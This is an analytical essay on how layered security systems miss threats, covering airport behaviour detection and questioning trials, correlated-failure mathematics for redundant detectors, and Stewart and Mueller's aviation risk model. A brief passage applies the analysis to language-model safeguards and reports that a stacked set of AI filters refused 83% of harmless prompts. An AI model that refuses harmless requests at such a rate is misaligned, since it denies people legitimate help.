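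It is also unclear whether the result applies to terrorists, since the study didn't include any known ones. TSA acknowledged that a large share of arrests following SPOT referrals were over immigration status. The agency argued that people in the country illegally and people planning an attack both fear discovery, and so behave alike. That might be true, but the study relied on this assumption without testing it.

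GAO examined the study in 2013 and could generally reproduce the results, but it objected to the design and the data. The officers knew which passengers they had selected at random and which they had picked for their behaviour. They may have searched the second group more thoroughly and so found more, which would inflate the ratio. TSA also collected the data unevenly, starting with 24 airports, adding one after three months, and adding 18 others more than seven months after that. Passengers and traffic change with the season, so some of the difference between the two groups might reflect when and where officers had screened them. DHS thought these limitations were minimal, but GAO thought they made the results inconclusive.

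GAO also reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of lie detection from the previous 60 years, and found that people who judge deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. Of the 25 SPOT officers it interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective, and officers at some airports referred passengers far more often than officers at others. GAO recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it had better evidence, but DHS disagreed. In 2017, GAO reported that TSA still lacked valid evidence for most of the signs.

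On this evidence, SPOT may have caught someone dangerous, but nobody could put a defensible miss rate on it, even though it had cost about $900 million by 2012. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, assumed that it would disrupt 1% of bomb plots, the figure they used for any layer whose contribution they judged negligible.

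### Testing the story

Questioning can work differently. Instead of looking for nerves, an officer can find out whether a passenger's account of herself holds up.

The Israeli airline El Al is famous for questioning its passengers. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe officers asking each passenger who paid for the ticket, when she booked and why she is travelling. If the answers are unsatisfactory, a second officer asks different questions, and staff may separate companions to see whether their stories match. Officers also watch body language and tone of voice. Chakrabarti and Strauss note that El Al had gone more than thirty years without a terrorist incident. But the airline also searches bags several times and guards its terminals heavily, so we can't tell from its record how much the questions contribute.

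The psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando designed a method called controlled cognitive engagement, which relies much more on the passenger's story. An agent starts with friendly conversation, asks open questions that commit the passenger to an account, and then asks about something the passenger should know if the account is true. Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* gives the example of a passenger who says he studied at Oxford. The agent might ask him how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. After three rounds of this, the agent either clears the passenger or sends him for closer screening.

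The researchers tested the method in working European airports. They randomly assigned 79 of 162 security agents to two weeks of training, and all but two passed. The other 83 kept using the standard interview for flights to the United States, in which agents ask every passenger the same questions and look for suspicious signs. Over eight months, the researchers sent in 204 mock passengers with tickets and false cover stories. Each had a week to prepare and was paid double for getting past the agent. The agents didn't know who the mock passengers were, and met only about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers.

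Agents using the new method detected 66% of the mock passengers, compared with less than 5% for the standard interview, according to the abstract of *Finding a needle in a haystack*. Accounts of the trial differ on some details, including whether each method faced about 200 mock passengers or about 100, but the gap in detection rates is too large for these differences to matter.

"Detected" here means that the agent flagged the passenger for further screening, according to Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014). Questioning is therefore another way of selecting people for a closer search, so we can compare it with a lottery. If agents flag 66% of attackers and the search misses 25% of those, the two steps together stop about half of all attackers. A lottery that picks 8% of passengers for the same search stops 6% of attackers.

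Agents apparently didn't flag a large share of everybody, which would have made that comparison meaningless. Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* reports that they stopped 3% of the genuine passengers who later agreed to take part, about the same as with the standard interview. Science News puts the share of all genuine passengers flagged at under 1% for both methods. On Pacific Standard's figures, the standard interview flagged 3% of the liars and about 3% of everyone else, so it did about as well as random selection would.

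These are striking results, but there are several reasons not to treat 34% as the miss rate for terrorists:

- The mock passengers risked losing £60, not going to prison. Mark Frank, a psychologist quoted by Science News, points out that they may have shown few signs of stress because they had little to fear. This would be unfair to the standard interview.
- They were all between 18 and 27, according to The Conversation's *Airport security measures aren't good enough*, which Dando wrote.
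- They were lying about who they were. A terrorist who travels under his own name and has a real reason for his trip needs to lie about much less.
- Ormerod and Dando have an interest in the result. In slides from a talk on the trial, Ormerod and Dando (2015) state that they market their products through a company named after the method.

The trial also didn't test SPOT directly, because SPOT officers mainly observed passengers and didn't read them a script. But the trial does suggest that looking for suspicious signs during a conversation adds very little.

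Inside Science reports that agents using the new method kept catching mock passengers who went through more than once. Each question depends on the previous answers, so a practice trip doesn't reveal what the next agent will ask. With a fixed script, a practice trip does reveal the questions, because passengers undergo exactly the same procedure on every flight, as University of Wolverhampton's *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful* notes. Good questioning may therefore share some of random checks' resistance to probing, although a few paid volunteers are a poor substitute for a group determined to learn how the screening works.

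### Heathrow, 1986

The classic example of questioning comes from London's Heathrow airport, where El Al security staff questioned Anne-Marie Murphy, a pregnant Irish woman, on 17 April 1986. She was about to fly to Tel Aviv and had already passed through the airport's own security checks. The staff then searched her bag and found a bomb. Her fiancé, Nezar Hindawi, had given her the bag, and she didn't know what was in it. A British court sentenced Hindawi to 45 years in prison.

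The case shows that questioning followed by a search can stop a bomb that other layers have missed, but not how often this happens. A layer that misses 90% of threats still has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten, and people will remember that one for decades. To judge how well the questioning works, we would need to know how many attackers El Al's staff had questioned in total and how many innocent passengers they had searched.

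It is also an awkward example of lie detection, because Murphy believed her account of the trip was true. In such a case, questions can bring out an odd circumstance, such as a bag that somebody else provided. A method that only tests honesty could easily pass an honest person who is unknowingly carrying a bomb.

Chakrabarti and Strauss tell a similar story from December 1999. Ahmed Ressam drove off a ferry in Washington state with explosives in his car, intending to bomb Los Angeles airport. An earlier check on his false name had found nothing. Diana Dean, a customs inspector, asked him routine questions, thought he seemed nervous and ordered the search that found the explosives. Here his manner prompted the search, which is a point in favour of watching for stress, but one success can't establish that method's miss rate either.

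### Different misses, and the price of finding them

Questioning and machines are likely to miss different threats. A scanner responds to an object's material or shape, which don't affect what a passenger says about her job, and a calm, well-rehearsed liar is as easy to X-ray as anyone else. Murphy's bomb had passed the airport's checks before El Al's caught it, and an honest courier who answers every question satisfactorily might still set off a machine.

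But machines and questioning may not miss people fully independently. A capable group may prepare both its device and its cover story carefully, and an incompetent group may botch both. Ormerod and Dando's trial can't settle this because it tested whether agents could spot a false story, not whether machines would have caught the same people with a weapon.

Questioning everybody would also take a lot of staff. Interviews in the trial lasted about three minutes each, so questioning the 3 million passengers on that busy Sunday would take 150,000 hours, or 18,750 agents each interviewing for eight hours without a break. SPOT had about 3,000 officers. At its cost per officer, 18,750 agents would cost about $1.25 billion a year, before allowing for days off or the two weeks of training each would need.

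The new method may also be a little slower than the old one. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) reports on interviews with 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, half with each method. The average interview took 3.12 minutes with the new method and 2.45 with the old. The paper describes this difference as not significant, although its printed test statistic would imply that it is. Passengers didn't seem to mind the new interview. They spoke about 203 words on average instead of 26, rated it more enjoyable and found it at least as acceptable, though one objected to questions about personal history.

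The harm from bias is harder to quantify. Stereotypes can influence a person's decision about whom to stop. Ormerod and Dando's slides include a field note about an agent who stopped a student because the agent was interested in nuclear proliferation and thought the student might be Korean. The student was Chinese. TSA told Congress that it trained SPOT officers not to profile by race or ethnicity and that it investigated complaints. GAO's 2013 report covered allegations that profiling had happened anyway.

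Such bias is unfair to the people officers keep stopping, and it can also raise the miss rate. An officer who pictures a terrorist as a young foreign man will pay less attention to a pregnant Irish woman. Ormerod and Dando argue that their method reduces stereotyping because agents put every passenger through the same kind of conversation, but the agent still judges the answers. Random selection avoids bias in choosing whom to search, but it means searching many people who have given no reason for suspicion.

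## How much does a stack of imperfect detectors miss?

Machines and questioning probably miss somewhat different people. To calculate their joint miss rate, you need each layer's miss rate and a measure of how much their misses overlap.

### The product rule and its correction

Suppose that two layers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of all threats. As in the earlier example of 1,000 threats, the joint miss rate is always *p₁* multiplied by the second layer's miss rate among the threats that the first one missed. Under independence, that second rate is simply *p₂*, which gives the product rule:

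joint miss rate = *p₁p₂*

Repeating the step for each further layer gives *p₁p₂p₃* and so on. With three or more layers, each layer's miss rate must stay the same whichever combination of the others has already failed, which is a stronger condition than each pair being independent.

When the layers aren't independent, the rule needs a correction. Score each threat 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it. The joint miss rate is the average of the two scores multiplied together, and the amount by which this average exceeds *p₁p₂* is the covariance of the scores. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), gives the *miss correlation*, φ. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two layers miss exactly the same threats. Rearranging gives:

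joint miss rate = *p₁p₂* + φ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

This is exact for any two layers that examine the same cases. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply it to the safeguards around language models. They point out that it can fail when one layer changes the case before the next examines it. For example, if a safeguard rewrites a prompt, the next safeguard judges a different prompt.

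For two layers that each miss 10% of threats, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Miss correlation (φ) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% |
| 1 (the same misses) | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.43, the stack misses 4.9% of threats, almost five times as many as multiplying the layers' miss rates would predict. That makes it equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports its measurements in similar units, and puts three judge models from one vendor at 1.46 layers.

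Testing each layer separately can guarantee only that the stack misses no more than its best layer does, because a threat that passes every layer has passed the best one. The lower limit on the stack's miss rate is usually zero. (Two layers must share some misses only if their miss rates add up to more than 100%.) Two layers that each miss 10% of threats could therefore jointly miss anything from none to 10%, and so could ten such layers.

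The separate miss rates also limit φ. If one layer misses 10% of threats and another misses 30%, φ can't exceed 0.51, because the second layer must miss some threats that the first one catches. At 0.51, the second layer misses everything the first one does, so it adds nothing. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing φ between pairs with different miss rates. At a φ of 0.5, stacking two layers that each miss 10% of threats would still help somewhat, but stacking this unequal pair would help very little.

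### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers can't be assumed to fail independently just because their builders never spoke to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written at NASA about a proposal to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the programs would hide any one team's mistakes.

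In this model, each program comes at random from the pool of all programs that teams might have written. Some inputs are harder than others, and the difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of programs in the pool that would get it wrong.

The same model fits officers at an X-ray screen. Let θ be the share of trained officers who would miss the threat in a particular image. Pick two officers at random and keep them apart. On any one image, they miss independently, so the chance that both miss is θ × θ. Over all images, one officer's miss rate is the average of θ, while the joint miss rate is the average of θ². The average of a square is larger than the square of the average unless θ never varies, because the difference between the two is the variance, and a variance can't be negative. So:

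joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose officers miss 2% of the threats in 90% of images and 80% of the threats in the other 10%. Out of 1,000 threats, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The first officer misses 18 easy ones and 80 hard ones, a miss rate of 9.8%. The second officer has the same overall miss rate, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.96%. But 80 of the 98 threats the first officer missed are hard. The second officer misses 64 of those 80 and, on average, fewer than one of the 18 easy ones. The true joint miss rate is therefore 6.4%, and φ is 0.62.

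A miss by the first officer makes it more likely that the image is a hard one, even though the officers neither copied each other nor shared a fault. This is *shared difficulty*, and keeping the officers further apart wouldn't reduce it.

Extra layers from the same pool help much less than multiplication predicts:

| Layers | Misses per million threats, by multiplication | Misses per million threats, with shared difficulty |
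|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 2 | 9,604 | 64,360 |
| 3 | 941 | 51,207 |
| 5 | 9 | 32,768 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 10,737 |

Ten of these layers miss slightly more threats than multiplying miss rates would predict for two. Almost all the threats that still get through are hard ones, and each new layer catches only a fifth of those that reach it.

The size of this effect depends on how much difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, both coins land tails 26% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected if they were independent. The effect is largest when most cases are easy and a few are very hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause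 no failures at all and a single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time. In the example they do so 0.37% of the time, more than 100 times as often, so a low miss rate is no evidence of independence.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if the programs failed independently, but seventeen if the inputs varied in difficulty as much as Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to assume.

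The spread was a guess, but an experiment soon supported the general result. Littlewood and colleagues describe how John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately developed versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have. Knight and Leveson also calculated how groups of three would perform under a majority vote. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Critics have often cited the shared failures as a reason against using multiple versions, which seems too harsh given the average improvement.

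Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the average over all the pairs that could have come from the pool, so anyone who has to defend a particular stack may have a pair that is better or worse than the formula predicts. Working out θ for a new threat also requires trying that threat on many separately built layers. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the dependence between versions "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured".

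### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, for every input, and the formula becomes:

joint miss rate = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

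Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the threats that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the stack then misses fewer threats than it would if the two methods' misses were independent.

The officers' figures can show this too. Suppose that each of two layers misses 80% of the tenth of threats that are hardest for it to detect, and 2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 9.8% of threats overall. The share of threats that both layers miss depends on how much those two tenths overlap.

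| Share of all threats that are hard for both layers | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same hard threats) | 6.4% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 3.4% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0 |
| None | 0.35% | −0.07 |

In the third row, the layers are independent, so they overlap as much as chance would produce. With no overlap, the stack misses about a third as many threats as it would with independent layers.

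Medicine has a real example of negative dependence, in which two kinds of COVID-19 test each tend to work when the other doesn't. A PCR test detects the virus itself, while an antibody test detects the body's response to it. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that this response can take weeks to develop, by which time the virus may be gone and the PCR test is likely to come back negative.

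Airport designers have also hoped that machines that sense different properties would make independent errors. In *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993), the National Research Council expected that checked baggage would need at least two kinds of detector, and discussed combining detectors that sense different physical characteristics "so that the responses are independent of one another". Sensing different characteristics makes independence more plausible but doesn't establish it. Littlewood and colleagues make this point about aircraft instruments that work on different principles. The sensors may fail for unrelated reasons, but the people who write their software may still find the same situations hard to handle.

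Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. I agree, since you would have to know which threats are hard for each layer, and a designer who knew that would probably fix the layers first. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that if two methods are equally good on average, using both is better than using one of them twice.

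When detectors aren't equally good, adding a different kind may not reduce misses the most. A second officer from the same pool lowers the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 6.4%. If the checkpoint instead added a completely independent machine that misses 70% of threats, the rate would fall only to 6.9%.

### Two kinds of error

Kobza and Jacobson (1996), in *Addressing the Dependency Problem in Access Security System Architecture Design*, analyzed dependence between airport security devices. They noted that nobody had published results on it, although it was critical to judging how well several devices would work together. They defined a measure of how strongly two devices' responses depend on each other and worked out its limits. They then examined how this dependence affects the whole system's Type I errors (false alarms) and Type II errors (misses), and compared dependent devices with independent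 ones. They also extended the analysis to a sequence of devices.

Their warning seems to have had little effect on how people model baggage screening. In *The impact of conditional dependence on checked baggage screening*, Nie (2019) found that almost all cost-benefit models with more than one device still assumed independence. In Nie's calculations, higher correlation raised the lowest achievable cost per bag and sometimes changed which devices were worth buying. An airport that wrongly assumes independence may therefore overrate its machines and also choose the wrong ones.

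The miss correlation measures how strongly two layers tend to miss the same threats, and a separate false-alarm correlation measures how strongly they tend to flag the same harmless cases. If an alarm from either layer stops a case, the combined false-alarm rate is the sum of the two layers' rates minus the share of harmless cases that both flag. Overlapping false alarms reduce the number of searches, because two alarms about the same harmless bag need only one. The best pair under this rule would miss different threats but flag the same harmless cases.

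An operator could instead require both layers to alarm before stopping a case. The formulas then swap places. The combined false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that both layers flag, while the combined miss rate is the sum of their miss rates minus the share that both miss. (Vets combine tests with equivalent formulas, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* does for a disease of sheep.)

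The table below uses two layers that each miss 10% of threats and flag 2% of harmless cases. For simplicity, both correlations are either 0 or 0.43.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either alarm stops a case, independent | 1% | 3.96% |
| Either alarm stops a case, φ = 0.43 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Both must alarm, independent | 19% | 0.04% |
| Both must alarm, φ = 0.43 | 15.1% | 0.9% |

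Under both rules, correlation moves the results closer to those of a single layer, which shrinks both the advantage and the drawback of each rule. Venzin (2012) found a similar pattern in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis for Detecting Explosives-related Threats*, which simulated how TSA might combine an old X-ray system with a new one. Positive correlation reduced detection when either system could raise the alarm, and increased it when both had to.

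One of Venzin's results shows how easily analysts can measure the wrong correlation. The two hypothetical systems detect 72% and 76% of explosives when each has a 10% false-alarm rate. Venzin estimates that, if they are uncorrelated and either can raise the alarm, together they will detect 100% at the same false-alarm rate. But two systems that miss 28% and 24% of threats independently would still both miss 6.7%. The estimates differ because Venzin calculates one correlation over threats and harmless items combined. Both systems alarm more often on threats, so their responses should be positively correlated in the combined data even if their misses are independent. Setting that correlation to zero therefore assumes that the systems miss different threats.

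### How false alarms accumulate

Most stacks let any layer stop a case, so false alarms accumulate across layers. If *n* independent layers each flag 2% of harmless cases, the stack flags 1 − 0.98ⁿ of them. Ten layers would flag 18%, or about 549,000 passengers on the busy Sunday described earlier. Twenty layers, the number TSA advertised, would flag 33%, or nearly a million passengers, though many of TSA's layers, such as hardened cockpit doors, don't flag passengers. The total would stay at 2% only if every layer flagged the same people.

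Calculations like this can also be too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the safeguards' separately measured rates to predict that a stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

Real detectors can be much worse than 2%. The National Academies' *Opportunities for Data Fusion*, a chapter from a 2007 report on transport security, assumes, based on field tests, that CT scanners raise an alarm on 30% of checked bags. A second machine that could also stop bags would increase that share, so the National Academies committee proposed using further machines to clear the alarms.

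Using a second check to clear alarms is a form of the agreement rule, because staff stop a bag only if both checks flag it. The second check therefore adds misses instead of false alarms. If a scanner misses 10% of threats and the second check wrongly clears 10% of the threats the scanner flags, the two steps together miss 19%. The committee thought trace detectors were good for raising alarms but risky for clearing them, because nobody had measured how often a bag with explosives inside has no residue on the outside. Cutting false alarms also helps staff find threats, because threats then make up a larger share of the bags they open, and people find more of what they are looking for when it is more common.

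Agreement between detectors is most useful when different harmless things set off each one. The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) gives the example of a sensor that detects nitroglycerin on a man who takes it for his heart. An image could show whether he is carrying a pill box or a vest full of dynamite. More copies of the same chemical sensor wouldn't help, because they would all react to the pills.

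The 2004 report goes further and argues that adding different types of sensor can reduce both misses and false alarms. Neither rule in the table reduces both, but a majority vote can. If three independent layers each miss 10% of threats and flag 2% of harmless cases, stopping only the cases that at least two layers flag would miss 2.8% of threats and stop 0.12% of harmless cases.

When officers find the same images hard, voting loses most of the improvement in misses. With the officers' mixture of easy and hard images, a vote among three misses 9.1% of threats, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% one officer misses. A vote among a very large number of officers would miss 10%, slightly more than one officer, because most officers miss each hard threat and outvote the few who see it. Eckhardt and Lee proved that a large panel can do worse than one member whenever more than half the pool fails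 on some inputs.

A more flexible approach is to keep each device's score, rather than just whether it sounded an alarm. *The Impact of Joint Responses of Devices in an Airport Security System* (Nie, Batta and colleagues, 2009) models an airport that judges each passenger on the scores from all the devices she passes. Two readings just below the alarm threshold might then justify a search that neither would justify alone. The National Academies reported in 2007 that checkpoint machines at most US airports couldn't share data. If a passenger and her bag both set off alarms, an officer had to connect the two. At one set of checkpoints in Phoenix's airport, though, staff at a central station could see the results from several linked machines.

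### What does a new layer catch that the others miss?

The most useful number when deciding whether to add a layer is its miss rate among the threats that the existing stack lets through. If the stack has a joint miss rate *J* and the new layer misses a share *m* of the threats that remain, the new joint miss rate is *J* × *m*. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the two-layer version of this formula and point out that even a strongly correlated layer is of some use if it catches anything the first one misses.

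A layer's overall miss rate can be a poor guide to *m*. Suppose a stack misses 50 of 1,000 test threats, and the operator can add one more layer. The first candidate misses 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 50 that the stack misses. The second misses 600, but only 20 of those 50. The first candidate has a much lower miss rate on its own, yet it would reduce the joint miss rate from 5% to 4%, while the second would reduce it to 2%.

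The same reasoning applies to false alarms. When any single alarm is enough to stop a case, a new layer creates extra work for staff only when it flags harmless cases that the existing layers would have let through. If most of its false alarms repeat ones that staff would have investigated anyway, the layer may add less work than its false-alarm rate suggests.

Measuring *m* takes many tests, and more as the stack improves. If the existing stack misses 1% of threats, an operator needs 10,000 test threats to find about 100 that get through. If the new layer catches half of those 100, the margin of error on *m* is still about ten percentage points either way.

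Showing that the whole stack has a very low joint miss rate also takes a lot of testing. By Littlewood and colleagues' calculation for safety systems, 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 cases requires about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure, and once in 10,000 requires about 46,000. These figures assume that the tests resemble the real cases, which an adaptive attacker will try to prevent. An AI developer can run thousands of test prompts automatically, whereas an airport needs someone to take each simulated threat through the checkpoint.

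## How has the miss rate of the whole aviation system been estimated?

By 2017, TSA was running about 12,000 covert tests a year, according to GAO. These tests covered checkpoints and baggage screening but not the other safeguards an attacker would have to get past, and TSA keeps the results secret. Public estimates of the whole system's miss rate therefore come from models, and most of the numbers in those models are based on judgement.

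### Counting the bombs that get through

A panel proposed a simple measure of progress in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Architectures* (1999), a chapter of a report on airport security equipment. Testers would send the same number of simulated bombs through the old system and the new one, and compare how many reached an aircraft:

security enhancement factor = bombs that pass the old system ÷ bombs that pass the new system

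The factor is the old system's joint miss rate divided by the new system's. If 100 of 400 test bombs pass the old system and 50 of 400 pass the new one, the factor is 2. It measures only relative improvement, so a factor of 2 could mean a fall from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%.

The panel worked through an invented example with 100 test bombs in checked bags. The old system has no security, so all 100 get on board. In the new system, prescreening software picks out suspicious passengers, a scanner examines their bags, and an operator studies the image whenever the scanner raises an alarm.

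| Step | Bombs that reach it | Bombs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 100 | 5 |
| Scanner | 95 | 5 |
| Operator | 90 | 36 |
| Whole system | 100 | 46 |

The three checks together miss 46 of every 100 bombs, so they reduce the number that get through by a factor of 100 ÷ 46, or 2.17. They miss almost half because each bomb has to be caught at every step. Bags that prescreening clears never go to the scanner, and bags that the scanner clears never go to the operator, so the misses add up instead of multiplying.

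Alarm resolution accounts for 36 of the 46 misses. A perfect scanner would only reduce the misses to 43, because it would send 95 bombs to the operators, who would clear 38 of them. Training the operators to recognise 80% of the bombs instead of 60% would cut the misses to 28 and raise the factor to 3.6.

The panel assumed that operators would do badly because they work in a hurry and nearly all the alarms they see are false. With one type of scanner, the panel observed that for every alarm operators resolved by opening the bag, they resolved more than 30 by looking at the display. The government's certification tests for scanners didn't include an operator, so they didn't cover the step that causes most of the misses in this example.

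A second way of resolving alarms helps even more. If staff also do a trace test on every bag that sets off the scanner, either the operator or the test can stop the bag. Suppose the test detects 80% of bombs. By the panel's rounded figures, it misses eight of the 36 bombs that the operators clear, so 18 bombs get through in total and the factor rises to about 5.6.

That calculation assumes that the operators and the trace test miss bombs independently. On its own, the test would miss 18 of the 90 bombs. If the operators also cleared those 18, 28 bombs would get through in total and the factor would be 3.6, no better than retraining the operators.

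The biggest improvement in the example comes from blast-resistant containers, which do not detect bombs. If the airline puts every selected passenger's bags in such a container, and the container always works, only the five bombs that prescreening missed can destroy an aircraft, so the factor is 20. The panel also noted that containers complement scanners, because containers hold small bombs better and scanners find large ones more easily.

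These results depend on the panel's assumption that the prescreening software would flag 95% of attackers. If it flagged only six in 19, as the real software did on September 11, the system in the table would stop 18 of the 100 bombs, for a factor of 1.2. The panel's other design, which puts every bag through a faster but less sensitive machine first, has a factor of 1.82 and doesn't depend on prescreening.

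The panel warned that its figures did not represent real performance. The government had only limited blind-test data on scanners and even less on the other parts of the system, so the panel recommended frequent blind tests of the whole system in working airports.

### Stewart and Mueller's 93%

Stewart and Mueller estimated the joint miss rate. They asked how often a terrorist organisation determined to bring down a US airliner would succeed with a bomb carried by a passenger. They started with TSA's list of 21 layers, removed five that they considered irrelevant or treated separately, and added two of their own: the bomb may not work, and the aircraft may survive the explosion.

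They had little data on how often each layer would disrupt an attack, so they mostly described the likelihood in words and converted the words into a percentage. "Probably not" means 25%, "highly improbable" 15% and "almost certainly not" 5%. Negligible layers get 1%.

| Layer | Chance of disrupting the attack |
|---|---|
| **Before boarding** | |
| Checkpoint screening | 30% |
| FBI-led task forces, police and tip-offs | 25% |
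| Intelligence | 15% |
| International partnerships, border officers, no-fly list and prescreening, patrol teams, dogs, document checkers, bomb appraisal officers | 5% each |
| Behaviour detection officers, security inspectors | 1% each |
| **On board** | |
| Passengers | 25% |
| Cabin crew | 5% |
| Other law enforcement officers | 1% |
| Air marshals (on 20% of flights, effective 5% of the time) | 1% |
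| **Added by Stewart and Mueller** | |
| The bomb is defective | 35% |
| The aircraft survives | 50% |

Subtracting each rate from 100% gives a miss rate, and Stewart and Mueller multiplied all 18 miss rates together. The first bracket below covers the layers before boarding, and the second covers those on board:

(0.85 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.95⁷ × 0.99²) × (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.99²) × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.069

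Out of 1,000 attempts, about 305 bombers board the aircraft. Of those, 213 get past everyone on board, 139 also have a bomb that works, and 69 bring the aircraft down. The system therefore disrupts 93.1% of attempts.

That figure includes two factors that aren't security checks: the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion. Together they cut the attacker's chance of success by two-thirds. Without them, the layers in the model disrupt 78.7% of attempts, and the 12 layers before boarding disrupt 69.5%. Including the two factors makes sense when estimating how often an airliner would be lost, but not when estimating how well layered screening works.

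Those two rates also have the strongest evidence. The failure rate for bombs is based on experience in the Middle East and North Africa, and the survival rate on descriptions of aircraft bombings since 1960. The checkpoint's 30% is much less certain. Stewart and Mueller report that a former chief risk officer of TSA put it at 75–85%, but that checkpoints often failed to detect hidden bombs in GAO's covert tests. The attacker's chance of success would fall from 6.9% to 2% if the checkpoint rate were 80%, and rise to 9.9% if the checkpoint caught nobody.

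Stewart and Mueller call their result robust because large changes to the rates rarely move the total by more than four percentage points. But when the total is near 100%, a few points can make a large difference to the share of attacks that get through. When they raise the rates of the security layers by half, for example, the total rises from 93.1% to 97.3%, which cuts the attacker's chance of success from 6.9% to 2.7%.

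### Are the 18 layers independent?

Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that their layers may not always be independent, since passengers might be less willing to tackle a bomber if they knew an air marshal was on board. But they think the layers are mostly independent. They argue that the checkpoint and the detection dogs work equally well whether or not there is an air marshal on the plane.

This shows only that the layers don't interfere with each other much. Like separately written programs, they can still fail together. A disciplined group that avoids police informants is probably also better at preparing for the checkpoint and at building a bomb that works.

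Stewart and Mueller make a similar assumption when they model a lone attacker. They halve the rates for intelligence and policing, because one person is harder to discover in advance. They also raise the checkpoint's rate to 45% and the chance of a defective bomb to 80%, because one person is likely to be less competent. The total rises to 97.9%, almost entirely because of the defective bombs, since the other three changes nearly cancel out. If competence affects both the checkpoint and the bomb, those two layers will tend to fail together when attackers vary in skill.

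Their second defence is that even if the layers aren't strictly independent, it wouldn't matter much, because doubling or halving the rates has little effect on the total. But this analysis varies only the layers' rates and still multiplies them together, so it doesn't test how the total would change if the layers' misses overlapped.

We can test the effect of overlap between layers by keeping every rate the same and assuming that any attacker who gets past the best layer in a group also gets past the rest of that group. The best layer before boarding is the checkpoint, which misses 70% of attackers, and the best on board is the passengers, who miss 75%. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.50, or 17.1%.

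| Which layers overlap fully | Attackers who get past all 16 security layers | Attackers who bring down the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None (all independent) | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| Those before boarding with each other, and those on board with each other | 52.5% | 17.1% |
| All 16 security layers | 70% | 22.8% |

In the second row, the system disrupts 82.9% of attempts. That is lower than any figure in Stewart and Mueller's sensitivity analysis, whose worst case is 85.6%. (That case halves the rates of all the layers before boarding, which by their own formula should give 87.1%.)

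Assuming full overlap is too pessimistic. For example, whether an air marshal is on a flight has little to do with whether the bomber's documents looked genuine. If the rates are right and the misses partly overlap, the attacker's chance of success is probably between 7% and 17%. Most attempts would still fail, as Stewart and Mueller conclude, but dependence between the misses matters more than they claim. The share of attackers who get past every person and machine could be more than twice what their model implies.

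### Attackers who adapt, and the Israeli approach

Stewart and Mueller also considered attackers who change their method. In one scenario, a group tricks an innocent person into carrying the bomb, so intelligence, police and the no-fly list detect nobody. The total falls to 88.6%. They argue that such a bomb would also be harder to make work. If half were defective, the total would rise to 91.2%.

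In another scenario, an airport employee helps the attacker, which makes the checkpoint, patrol teams, dogs, inspectors and bomb appraisal officers useless. Random checks on employees catch 5% of such plots. Stewart and Mueller give a total of 88.3%, but their rates produce that figure only if the random checks are left out. Including the checks raises it to 88.9%. They estimate that the total would be 91.8% if the airport screened every employee as thoroughly as it screens passengers.

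They conclude that it is difficult to imagine an adaptive terrorist dramatically improving the odds. But by their own figures, insider help makes the attacker over 50% more likely to succeed. Each scenario also disables one set of layers and leaves the others at full strength, which again assumes that the layers fail independently. An attacker skilled enough to recruit an insider might well do better than average against the remaining layers.

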